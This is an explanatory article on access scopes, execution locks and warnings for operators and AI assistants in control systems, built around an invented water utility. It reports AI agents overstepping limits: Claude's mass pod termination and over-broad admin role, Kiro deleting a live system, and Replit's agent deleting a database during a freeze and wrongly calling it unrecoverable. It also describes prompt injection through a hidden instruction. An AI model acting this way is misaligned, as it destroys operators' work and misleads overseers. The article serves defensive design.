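# Operator scope limits, locks and warnings in AI-assisted control systems

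## What operator limits and notices are meant to stop

Operator limits are restrictions that engineers build into the software people use to run power grids, water plants, hospitals, cloud services and the computing clusters that train AI models. They determine which commands each person can give and when a command takes effect. The software usually also shows notices, such as a warning that a command is dangerous or conflicts with a colleague's work. Both limits and notices are older than AI, but they matter more now because some of this software includes an AI assistant that can draft commands and, in some installations, send them.

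Operator limits and notices should stop high-impact actions, which are commands whose harm is large and hard to undo. The hardest case is a unilateral action, which one person takes without the agreement of anyone else who has a say in it. Whether limits and notices prevent a person from doing great harm alone or only slow them down depends a good deal on who the person is and what they want.

### Operators, control systems and AI assistants

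A control system is the software and devices through which commands change a physical plant or a computing service. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic mechanism for physical plant. A sensor measures a property of the process, such as pressure, and sends the value to a controller. The controller works out a response from that value and a set point, which is the target value, and then drives actuators such as valves, breakers, switches and motors. People watch the process and change set points on a screen called a human-machine interface. In a water network, the pumps and tanks are far apart, so a control room gathers readings from remote stations and sends commands back to them, an arrangement called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). One operator can then monitor or control the entire network from a desk in near real time.

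An operator is a person authorized to give commands to a control system. NIST's list of threats to such systems includes disgruntled employees, malicious insiders and ordinary human error, as well as hostile governments and outside intruders. Employees already have working accounts, so firewalls and passwords do little to prevent their sabotage or mistakes. Operator limits are meant to reduce this risk by restricting what authorized users can do.

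An AI assistant is an AI system inside the operator's tool, and it can have three roles. As an adviser, it reads data and suggests what to do, and the operator acts. As an executor, it sends commands itself, with the rights of the operator who asked. As a checker, it examines commands written by a person or another program and flags or holds the doubtful ones.

The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses an AI assistant that can operate the machine. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. The accelerator has more than 230,000 process variables, the named values that software can read or set. Interrupting the beam means losing at least half an hour and disturbs dozens of experiments. In their demonstration,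 a user asked in plain English for a test that moved a set of adjustable magnets through their range and back while measuring the size of the beam. The assistant looked up each magnet's past range in the archive, found the right variables, wrote the scripts, ran the test and plotted the result. Preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert would have needed. The laboratory has configured the assistant so that an operator must approve anything that changes the machine. But the operator approves a stage of a plan, and a stage can contain many commands. This test measured each magnet at 30 points in both directions.

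Government advice on executors is cautious. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies at home and abroad. The document places language models mostly in business networks, away from the equipment. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA also wants logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from any human user's. If an executor sends commands under the operator's name, an investigator cannot tell afterwards which commands came from the operator and which came from the assistant.

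### Access scope, execution lock and notice

Access scopes, execution locks and notices are common in these tools. An access scope is the set of equipment, commands, values and times open to one account. An execution lock holds a command until a stated condition is met, such as a colleague's consent or a closed valve. A notice informs the operator or a colleague but does not block commands by itself. A conflict warning is a notice that a command clashes with another command, the state of the plant or a rule.

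One published design contains all three. ALICE is an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and its Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detector times collisions and signals when the rest of the experiment should record. Without it, ALICE cannot take physics data. Shift staff watch the detector around the clock and follow written procedures when something fails, while expert teams maintain the configuration and the underlying safety logic. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose giving shift staff a language model that searches approved documents and records of past problems, then suggests a diagnosis.

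The assistant would start read-only. It could query measurements, alarm histories and documentation, but its access scope would contain no command that changes anything. At a later stage the designers would add what they call Quick Commands: buttons that each run one pre-approved procedure within fixed bounds, for example a reset of a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions. Each button would have three gates in front of it:

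- **Role.** Only users with the right privileges can see or trigger the command.
- **Confirmation.** The assistant never starts a change on its own. It shows the proposed command with a justification in words and a preview of the low-level operations, and the operator has to confirm.
- **State of the equipment.** The command service compares the request with the current state of the detector. An unexpected beam condition or a conflicting alarm blocks the action, and the operator gets a message to that effect.

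The role requirement and the fixed bounds are limits on access scope. The other two gates are execution locks, one of which requires a click and the other requires the equipment to meet a condition. The notices are alerts about anomalies, automatic texts or e-mails to experts, and the message that explains why a command was blocked.

All of this is a proposal, with no results from service. Mermer and colleagues plan laboratory tests and then a pilot. The pilot would measure how often operators rate a suggestion as correct, how long a diagnosis takes, how many manual interventions a shift needs, how fast the assistant answers, and how staff judge their workload and their trust in the assistant. These measures are sensible for a tool meant to speed up fault-finding, but they do not include the number of harmful commands stopped, so even a successful pilot would not show how much protection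 the gates provide.

### An invented water utility

Suppose a water utility has 40 control-room staff and an AI assistant that can send commands. Together they issue 10,000 commands a month, of which 10 are dangerous, meaning each would do serious harm if it ran.

So one command in a thousand is dangerous. If the commands are shared evenly, each member of staff handles 250 a month, with one dangerous command every four months. If the utility required confirmation for every command, its staff would confirm 9,990 harmless ones a month to catch the 10 dangerous ones. After enough harmless requests, people tend to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. CISA makes a related point about AI systems in plants, telling owners to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

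The figures leave out who gave the 10 commands, and why.

### Error, mistake and determination

Suppose one of the 10 raises the disinfectant dose from the usual 1.5 milligrams per litre to 15. Three different kinds of people could have sent it.

The first operator left out a decimal point and entered 15. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes this as a slip, an action that did not go as planned, like pressing the wrong button or reading the wrong gauge. Well-trained people make slips in familiar work because it needs little concentration. HSE says training cannot eliminate slips, though better design makes them rarer. A notice works well for this operator. When it shows that the new dose is ten times the old one, the operator sees the error and corrects it without being forced to, since they never wanted 15.

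The second operator means to type 15. A faulty sensor shows almost no disinfectant in the water, and the operator raises the dose to protect the public. HSE calls this a mistake, in which "we do the wrong thing believing it to be right". Mistakes tend to occur when a situation is new or training has fallen short, and people fall back on a rule they remember from a similar case. *Human factors*, from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, likewise classes slips as failures of action and mistakes as failures of planning. A warning that the dose is high gives this operator no new information, because the operator chose a high dose on purpose. A notice that a second sensor downstream reads normal might work, because the operator did not take that reading into account. A colleague might also catch the mistake, provided that the colleague is not looking at the same faulty reading.

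The third is the determined operator, who understands the warning, intends the action and will work to complete it. The nearest category in HSE's scheme is the violation, a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. HSE describes most violations as well-meaning attempts to get the job done and says they are rarely malicious. An engineer who is sure the dosing rule is out of date will read the warning and click past it, and so will a saboteur who wants to poison the supply.

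A notice works by drawing an operator's attention to a danger or explaining it. A determined operator is already paying attention and knows the danger, so a control with an excellent record against slips may not stop them. That record can even be misleading. If warnings cut the utility's dangerous commands from 10 a month to 2, managers will rightly be pleased, but the warnings may have stopped only slips, and the remaining 2 commands may be deliberate.

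Telling the three kinds of operator apart is difficult even after the event. HSE warns that observers often take a poorly trained worker's mistake for a violation. European aviation law has a principle for such judgements called "just culture", which *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) quotes. It protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Investigators can apply that test because they have interviews, records and time. Control software has only a few seconds and the command itself, and a command to set the dose at 15 is identical from all three operators.

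One way to avoid this difficulty is to use a control that does not depend on the reason for the command. If the access scope of every control-room account ends at 3 milligrams per litre, the system blocks any command above that limit, whoever sends it. This fits the hierarchy of controls, a workplace-safety ranking that Johnsen and Park use to set priorities. The ranking starts with eliminating the hazard, followed by substituting something safer, engineering measures (in which Johnsen and Park include alarms and displays), procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Making a command unavailable is close to elimination, whereas a notice belongs with the alarms. The drawback is that the cap also blocks an operator who has good reason to go above 3 in a real contamination.

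### Soft and hard controls

A soft control is one that the person facing it can pass on their own authority, such as an "Are you sure?" prompt or a rule that the operator must type a reason before continuing. A hard control blocks the person unless someone else or a physical condition allows them to proceed. Two-person approval is a hard control for the first person, because their command runs only after a second authorised person confirms it. A mechanism that keeps a pump from starting until a valve is open is also a hard control.

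The same control can be soft for one person and hard for another. NIST recommends keeping the key switches on industrial controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming them. On many of these devices, that position blocks changes to the program. This is a hard control for anyone at a distant console but a soft one for an engineer at the cabinet who has the key and can turn the switch.

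Software locks can be loosened by changing their settings. The Berkeley assistant runs on a framework designed for accelerators and other safety-critical sites (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*). The framework can pause before any step with side effects and wait for a person to approve, edit or reject the proposed step. Operators can also change the approval settings with short typed commands while the system is running. The designers wanted this flexibility because a harmless analysis needs less supervision than a change to the machine. But if a site lets an operator relax approval for changes to the machine, the lock is soft for that operator, though it remains hard for colleagues who lack the right to alter the setting.

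Locks that require a human to approve an AI assistant's commands are a control on the assistant. When the operator who made the request also approves it, the lock may catch a bad script, but however strict its settings, it does not hinder an operator who wants the harmful result. The confirmation step in the CERN proposal has the same limit. A shift operator cannot click past the check on the state of the equipment, but the expert teams who maintain the detector's configuration and safety logic can presumably bypass it much more easily.

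Suppose that 4 of the 40 staff at the water utility are shift leaders who can edit the dose cap. The cap is then hard for 36 people and soft for 4. If the AI assistant acts with the rights of whoever is logged in and can change settings on request, a shift leader can change the cap just by asking, without knowing where the setting is. The utility could require a second person's approval for any change to the cap, which would make it hard for all 40, but it would then need to check who can switch off that requirement.

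## Deciding what one operator may do alone

A shift leader who can edit the dose cap can also get around it, so the water utility cannot set limits on one command without knowing what else each account can do. It needs the full list of commands before it can decide which ones any of its 40 control-room staff may give alone.

### Listing and ranking the commands

Engineers write down every command the control system accepts, including those nobody uses, and rank each by four properties. The size of the harm is the damage the command does if it runs at the worst possible moment. Reversibility is whether staff can put things back afterwards. Speed is the time between the command and the damage, which determines whether anyone can step in. Reach is the number of customers, machines or sites that one command affects. Part of the utility's list might look like this:

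| Command | Worst harm | Can staff undo it? | Time until harm | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence an alarm | Staff miss a fault | Yes, if someone notices | Minutes to hours | One piece of equipment |
| Stop a pump | Low pressure | Yes, within minutes | About an hour | Part of a district |
| Raise the disinfectant dose | Illness | Not for water people have already drunk | Hours | Everyone the plant supplies |
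| Edit the dose cap | Allows any dose | Yes, until someone uses the new cap | None by itself | Every account under the cap |

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use a similar ranking for events in which people lose control of an AI system. They rank each event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started). They also advise anyone who gives an AI system a new means of acting to consider every action this makes possible, including those outside the intended task. The same advice applies to an inventory of human operators' commands, because people can also use a command in ways that were not intended.

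Engineers can easily rank the last command in the table, editing the cap, too low. It harms nobody immediately, but it removes the limit on a command that can make a whole town ill. A command that changes a limit should therefore rank at least as high as the most harmful command the limit restricts. The same applies to commands that create accounts, grant rights or switch off logs.

The next step is to find the worst thing someone could do with each account. Job titles are a poor guide. A maintenance engineer who logs in twice a year to read pump speeds may have an account that can stop every pump. Rights in separate systems can also be more dangerous together than separately, for instance when one person can both change the dose and alter the stored water-quality readings.

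Many small commands can amount to a large one, too. Suppose the utility limited each change of dose to 0.2 milligrams per litre but had no cap on the dose itself. An operator could go from 1.5 to 15 milligrams per litre in 68 allowed steps. Or suppose the network has 12 pumps and can spare any three. An operator who routinely stops one pump could repeat the same command until all 12 were off and the town had no water. Limits on single commands don't prevent either outcome, so the utility also needs limits on totals, such as the highest dose, the change allowed per hour and the number of pumps that can be off at once.

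Computing clusters have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which the company's AI model, Claude, tried to end processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that a cluster manages as units. Claude had also queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Engineers routinely end single processes, so a rule based only on the type of command would probably not have flagged these commands.

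Designers have made little progress on limits of this kind for AI assistants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how organizations control what AI systems do on a person's behalf. It identifies two main unresolved gaps, which are limits on accumulated actions and enforcement at the moment the AI system uses a tool.

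An inventory also goes out of date whenever the utility adds equipment, and it can miss harm that spreads from one system to another. Stix and colleagues recommend looking for such harm through threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong) and red teaming (having specialists try to cause the failure under controlled conditions).

### The unilateralist's curse

Once the utility has ranked its commands, it can count the people able to give each of the worst ones. Suppose each person who can set an extreme dose has a chance p = 0.5% per year of doing serious harm with it, for whatever reason. The chance that one person causes no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n people causes harm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

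If each of the 40 staff has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a disaster with the command, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18% a year. If the utility restricts the command to its four shift leaders and one water chemist, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The 0.5% is invented, but for any small individual probability, the total risk is roughly proportional to the number of people, so going from 40 people to five cuts it to about an eighth. Over ten years, though, the five people still have about a 22% chance of at least one disaster between them, compared with 87% for the 40.

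Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this formula to describe a problem that arises even among people who mean well. In their model, everyone wants the common good and nobody gains personally. Each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value, V\*, plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful (V\* is negative), the chance that one person wrongly judges it worthwhile is p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x.

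If an action has a true value of −1 and people's estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, each able to act alone, the chance that at least one does is about a half, and with 40 it is 99.9%. The group's average estimate can be sound, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to rise as more people make estimates. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and did not. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

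At the utility, this is the operator whom the faulty sensor misled. If 40 people saw the same odd reading and 39 decided to wait for a second one, the dose would still go up because one person raised it. Vetting staff for loyalty doesn't prevent this, because the person who acts is trying to protect the public. Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse is milder for actions people can reverse, though people still waste effort on the repair and may notice the damage too late. A short list of users is therefore most needed for commands that the inventory marks as hard to undo.

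The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, and in a control room they often aren't. Operators have the same training and may be reading the same broken sensor. In the extreme case where all 40 always make the same error together, the chance of harm falls from 18% to one person's 0.5%, but a colleague's check would be useless. A bad procedure or a bitter labour dispute can also raise everyone's p in the same year.

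The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally risky. The five people who keep the command will probably be senior staff, who should make fewer mistakes but know much more about how to do deliberate damage. The 2.5% figure holds only if they are about as risky as the other 35.

Bostrom and colleagues consider several ways for a group to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Members can share their information, or each can demand stronger evidence before acting. Under one set of assumptions, a lone decision-maker should act if the estimated value of acting is above zero, while each member of a group of two should require an estimate above 0.54, and each member of a group of four an estimate above 1. A group can also agree on who decides. To show that almost any such agreement would help, they test a rule that only the tallest person may act. In their simulation, this rule does nearly as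 well as the calculated thresholds, although it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own errors. An access scope works the same way but selects people by job instead of height. The software blocks everyone else, so the rule doesn't depend on self-restraint.

There is a serious historical objection to discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission to argue that acting alone does more good than harm.

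The objection has less force in a control room, because an operator with an unpopular idea about dosing can usually raise it at a meeting, but it does apply to commands that make things safe. When any one person can block an action, the curse works in reverse and the group acts too rarely. A utility that needed all 40 staff to agree before lowering a dangerous dose would keep exposing people to it until the last one replied. It makes more sense to let very few people raise the dose above 3 milligrams per litre and let anyone on shift return it to 1.5, because 1.5 is known to be safe. The same reasoning doesn't extend to shutting down the whole plant, since a hospital may depend on the water.

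### Drawing the access scopes

The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its tasks require. NIST's catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, applies this principle to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", in wording that STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces. An AI assistant that sends commands for an operator is such a process. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on security for industrial control systems, groups comparable access requirements under the heading "use control".

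Most organizations apply the principle through roles. An administrator gives rights to a role, such as shift leader, and everyone in that role inherits them, so the administrator doesn't have to set up each account separately. However, NIST warns that roles can give people more access than their work requires. A role has to cover the most demanding job done by anyone in it, so the other members get rights they never use. People who change jobs may also keep their old role along with the new one.

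A finer method is attribute-based access control, in which rules depend on the person, the action, the equipment and circumstances such as time and place. The utility could let the water chemist change doses at one plant, from the control room, during the chemist's shift. It could add a limit on values, such as the dose cap.

Grid and water operators often divide a network into areas of responsibility, so that each account can command only the equipment in its own area. Unlike a role, this limits how much of the network one person can harm. Suppose the utility splits its network into four districts with ten staff each. The chance that someone does serious harm in a given year remains 18%, because 40 people still have the command. But the harm is now limited to a quarter of the network, and the yearly chance for residents of any one district drops to about 5%. The benefit disappears if one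 operator takes over all four districts at night, when fewer colleagues are around to notice a bad command.

Rights can also expire. NIST's catalogue includes automatic management of temporary accounts and the disabling of accounts that belong to high-risk individuals. If a contractor needs a dangerous right for two weeks a year, removing it for the other 50 weeks leaves far less time for a slip or for a thief to use a stolen password. This helps much less against a determined operator, who can wait for the two weeks or invent a reason to request the right. NIST also notes that when an administrator removes someone from a group, the person may keep access until they next open the file or system. In a control room where a screen stays open for the whole shift, a right cancelled at noon might therefore last until evening.

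Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. According to the NIST text in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, it is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". One of the text's examples is that staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit logs, since they could grant themselves a right and hide the evidence. The text also advises organizations to consider all their systems when dividing duties, because duties on different systems may conflict.

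By that standard, the utility is wrong to let the same four shift leaders edit the dose cap and set the dose. It could give control of the cap to five engineers outside the control room. If each person again has a 0.5% yearly chance of being dangerous, each group has a 2.5% chance of including at least one such person. Assuming independence, the chance that both groups include one in the same year is about 0.06%.

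That assumption is especially doubtful here, because a shift leader who wants the cap raised could persuade a well-meaning engineer to do it with a plausible story about contamination. Separation of duties therefore protects better when the engineers can check the story for themselves. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single command, and it has the same weakness if the second person knows only what the first one tells them.

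### What an AI assistant changes

An AI assistant needs access rights to send commands. The utility can give it a powerful account of its own or let it use its current user's rights, but either arrangement can give someone more power than the utility intended.

Giving the assistant a powerful account creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide rights carries out a request for someone who lacks them. Suppose a trainee can only read data, while the assistant's account can change doses everywhere. If the trainee asks the assistant to raise a dose, the dosing controller runs the command because it came from an account with permission. The controller would have refused the same command from the trainee's own account.

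Surapani and colleagues argue that at this point a system has to check both the assistant's credentials and whether the right person authorized this particular action for this task. They write that in a well-built system, authority can shrink but never grow as one party passes it to the next. For the utility, this would mean running a command only if both the trainee's account and the assistant's have permission to run it.

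Giving the assistant the operator's own rights prevents the trainee from gaining power through it, but most tasks need far fewer rights. When a shift leader asks for a summary of last night's alarms, the assistant also has the right to change doses. If it then reads a maintenance report in which someone has hidden an instruction, it may carry out that instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the confused deputy problem, because an outsider uses the assistant to act with the shift leader's authority. The utility can reduce the danger by matching the assistant's rights to the task, such as giving it read-only access while it summarizes alarms.

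An assistant may also choose a broad right when a narrow one would do. Anthropic reports that a user inside the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch before Claude could grant the role. Human administrators in a hurry make the same choice, because a role that permits everything never produces a permission error. An assistant that can both grant rights and use them also breaks the separation of duties.

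Speed makes the problem of small commands worse. A person sending a command every ten seconds would take about 11 minutes to complete the 68 steps from 1.5 to 15 milligrams per litre, and a colleague might notice in that time. An assistant sending ten commands a second would take about seven seconds. The utility can slow both by limiting the total change per hour, and it should test that limit at the assistant's pace.

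The assistant also affects the unilateralist's curse. If it can act without asking, it becomes a 41st decision-maker. If all 40 operators rely on its advice, their errors become less independent, because it may give them all the same misreading of a sensor. A second operator who consults the same assistant adds little protection.

CISA wants logs to record an AI system under its own identity, but the log also has to show whose authority the assistant was using. Surapani and colleagues set three conditions for any AI action with serious consequences: a person can trace it to a human, it stays within what that human delegated, and someone can challenge it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. For the utility, a useful entry would name the assistant, the operator it was working for, the task and the command. Without the operator's name, a saboteur could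 blame the software for a command they had asked for. Even a perfect log identifies the person only afterwards, which may not deter someone who expects to be caught.

Official guidance on this is still in preparation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project is adapting the catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including assistants that act on their own, alone or in groups. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". At that point, NIST still listed the versions for these assistants as proposals. Until NIST finishes them, a utility has to work out for itself how general rules such as least privilege apply to an assistant.

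### How scopes widen in use

Access scopes tend to grow after the design is finished, because people notice at once when they lack a permission but rarely notice when they have one they don't need. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this for Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the developer must approve a command before it runs. Developers who tire of approving commands can write an allow-rule, which lets a whole class of commands run without approval.

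In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of the rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

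Anthropic does not make clear whether those percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, about 48% of users had given the tool almost unlimited permission through allow-rules. If they refer only to those with a rule, the figure is about 24%. Users could also stop the permission questions in other ways. About 62% of users had at some time either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped.

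Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of the questions with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the old arrangement worked badly. The lost questions may also have offered little protection, since paid testers in an Anthropic study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A developer also has more freedom over a laptop than an operator has over a water plant. Still, these developers were free to loosen a limit that slowed them down, and a large share did. A plant that lets operators write their own exceptions should expect something similar.

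The new automated mode ignores the broadest allow-rules because they would let commands skip the check. It doesn't delete them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so the tighter scope is a soft control for a user who is free to switch.

A cloud service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 that involved overly broad permissions. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. According to four people familiar with the matter, AWS engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool change a system that customers used, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers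 had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon disputed much of this in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting.

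The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company said more narrowly that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

The two accounts of the December outage differ over whether to blame the AI tool, Kiro, but they largely agree that it was working with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were broader than they should have been. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the system by hand with the same permissions. An engineer might also have stopped to think before deleting a live system, though neither account settles that. The default request for authorization did not prevent the deletion, but a narrower scope would have, whoever made the choice.

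Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers, and gave staff more training. These safeguards are compatible with Amazon's explanation that user error was the cause, although The Decoder argues that adding them only after the event is in tension with it. People will keep making errors, but the company can limit how much damage one error does.

Amazon came close to that view after a later series of outages. It said that only one involved AI and that AI was not the cause. According to Fortune (2026), the company said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Internal documents had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*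 reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership was also encouraging engineers to use these tools more, with a goal of 80% weekly use, and tracked adoption closely. If a tool works with its user's permissions, every new user gives it another set of old and possibly excessive rights. A company in that position would do well to review permissions before it introduces the tool. NIST's catalogue includes such reviews, and the simplest version removes any right that nobody has used for a year. At the water utility, that would remove much needless access, but it would also remove the right to set a high dose in a real contamination, which the staff may need once in ten years.

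## Locks that hold a command until a condition is met

A utility can put an execution lock on a right that its staff may need once in ten years, instead of removing the right. A command to set a high dose then waits until a colleague agrees, a reading confirms the contamination, or an hour has passed. How much this protects the public depends on what the lock waits for, which part of the control system holds the command, and who can remove the lock.

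People sometimes mistake an instruction for a lock. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the live records. The project was less than two weeks old, so the freeze held for days at most. The agent also reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin recovered it.

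The freeze existed only as text in the agent's conversation. The agent still had permission to delete the database, and nothing between the agent and the database checked for a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. Both changes prevent the agent from running the dangerous command, even when it ignores an instruction.

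A code freeze announced to engineers only by e-mail is worth having because most people will comply, but it does not stop anyone who misses or ignores the message. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) bases a design on this difference between requesting compliance and enforcing it. The design is for AI agents that operate Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers. He assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and accepts only controls that still hold in that case. He therefore treats instructions to the model as good practice but not as a guarantee.

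### What each lock waits for

Engineers can choose from several kinds of lock. For a determined operator, the main difference between them is whether one person can meet the condition alone.

| Lock | The command waits until | What one determined operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | The equipment is in a safe state | Cause any harm that is possible in that state |
| Select-before-operate | The operator sends a second, matching message | Send the second message |
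| Two-person approval | A second authorized person confirms it | Try to persuade that person |
| Waiting time | A set period passes without a cancellation | Wait, if nobody is watching |
| Rate or size limit | The total is back under the limit | Spread the harm over a longer time |
| Renewed authorization | Someone or something has recently confirmed that work may continue | Act before the current authorization runs out |

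An interlock allows a command only when the plant is in a specified state. Suppose the utility's dosing pump can run only while a flow meter shows water moving through the main, since disinfectant pumped into still water would build up and reach the first customers in concentrated form. The engineers need a sensor, a rule and a decision about what happens when the sensor fails. The interlock works equally well against slips, mistakes and sabotage, but only for the danger the engineers anticipated. It would not stop an operator from setting the dose to 15 milligrams per litre while water is flowing normally, because the condition is met.

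To cover that case, the engineers could add an interlock that stops the pump when the treated water contains more than 3 milligrams per litre. The interlock would need its own sensor, because if it used the faulty one that misled the well-meaning operator, it would let the overdose continue.

Select-before-operate is common on power grids, where a wrong click can open a breaker and cut power to a town. The console first sends a message naming one device and one action. The device checks the request and reports what it has selected. It acts only if a second message from the console matches the first and arrives within a time limit. The substation communication standards DNP3 and IEC 61850 both include this procedure. It catches garbled messages and lets operators notice that they picked breaker 41 instead of breaker 14. But because one person sends both messages, it is a soft control, and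 it delays an operator who intends to open breaker 41 by only a few seconds.

A waiting period gives other people a chance to object. Amazon's cloud service for encryption keys waits at least seven days before it deletes a key, because data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable afterwards. The key stops working during the wait, so any program that still needs it fails while administrators can still cancel the deletion, and someone is more likely to notice. The water utility could delay any increase in the dose cap by 24 hours and show the pending change to every shift leader. The change would take effect unless someone objected, so the delay protects nobody if no one reads the message. The delay would also need an emergency exception to be workable during a real contamination.

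Limits on rate and size are meant to prevent harm that builds up from small commands. Podala Narasimha's design limits how many changes each agent can make in a given period, as well as its computing and spending. Software called a circuit breaker halts the agent after repeated failed repairs of the same item, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. A person then takes over. His example is an agent that makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker.

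Renewed authorization makes stopping the default, so work continues only while someone or something keeps allowing it. A train's vigilance device, for example, brakes the train if the driver stops responding. Software usually does this with credentials that expire quickly. If the utility's credentials lasted 15 minutes, a right that an administrator cancelled at noon would be gone by 12:15, even on a screen left open for the whole shift. Quick expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but it does little about an operator who is still employed and whose credential renews automatically.

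### Screen, server and device

The utility can enforce the same rule in three places. If the cap of 3 milligrams per litre is set in the screen software, the dose field rejects any higher number. This check is inexpensive and immediately shows the operator why the number was rejected. However, it covers only that screen. A script, an older console or an AI assistant with its own connection can bypass the field and send 15, and whoever maintains the screen software can delete the check.

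A check in the server is much stronger than one in a single tool, as long as the server is the only route to the equipment, because it covers every tool that sends commands through the server and only the server's administrators can remove it. Cloudflare (2024), which runs a large network of data centres, describes Zinc, its internal tool for managing servers. Every employee who uses Zinc has an individual account with permissions for their job, and the company writes that this "makes modifications to production systems impossible without approval". That is true only if nobody can reach the servers without going through Zinc. Some engineers presumably need direct access in case Zinc fails, and they would not face the same lock.

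A limit set in the device holds even when the server is down or an intruder controls the server. The dosing controller could reject any set point above 3 milligrams per litre, whatever the source. An engineer with programming access could still change this limit, which at many sites means someone standing at the cabinet with a key. The utility could also install a pump too small to deliver more than 3 milligrams per litre at normal flow, so that raising the limit would require a mechanic and a new pump. But the same pump would produce 6 milligrams per litre if the flow fell by half. A small pump also can't deliver a high dose in an emergency.

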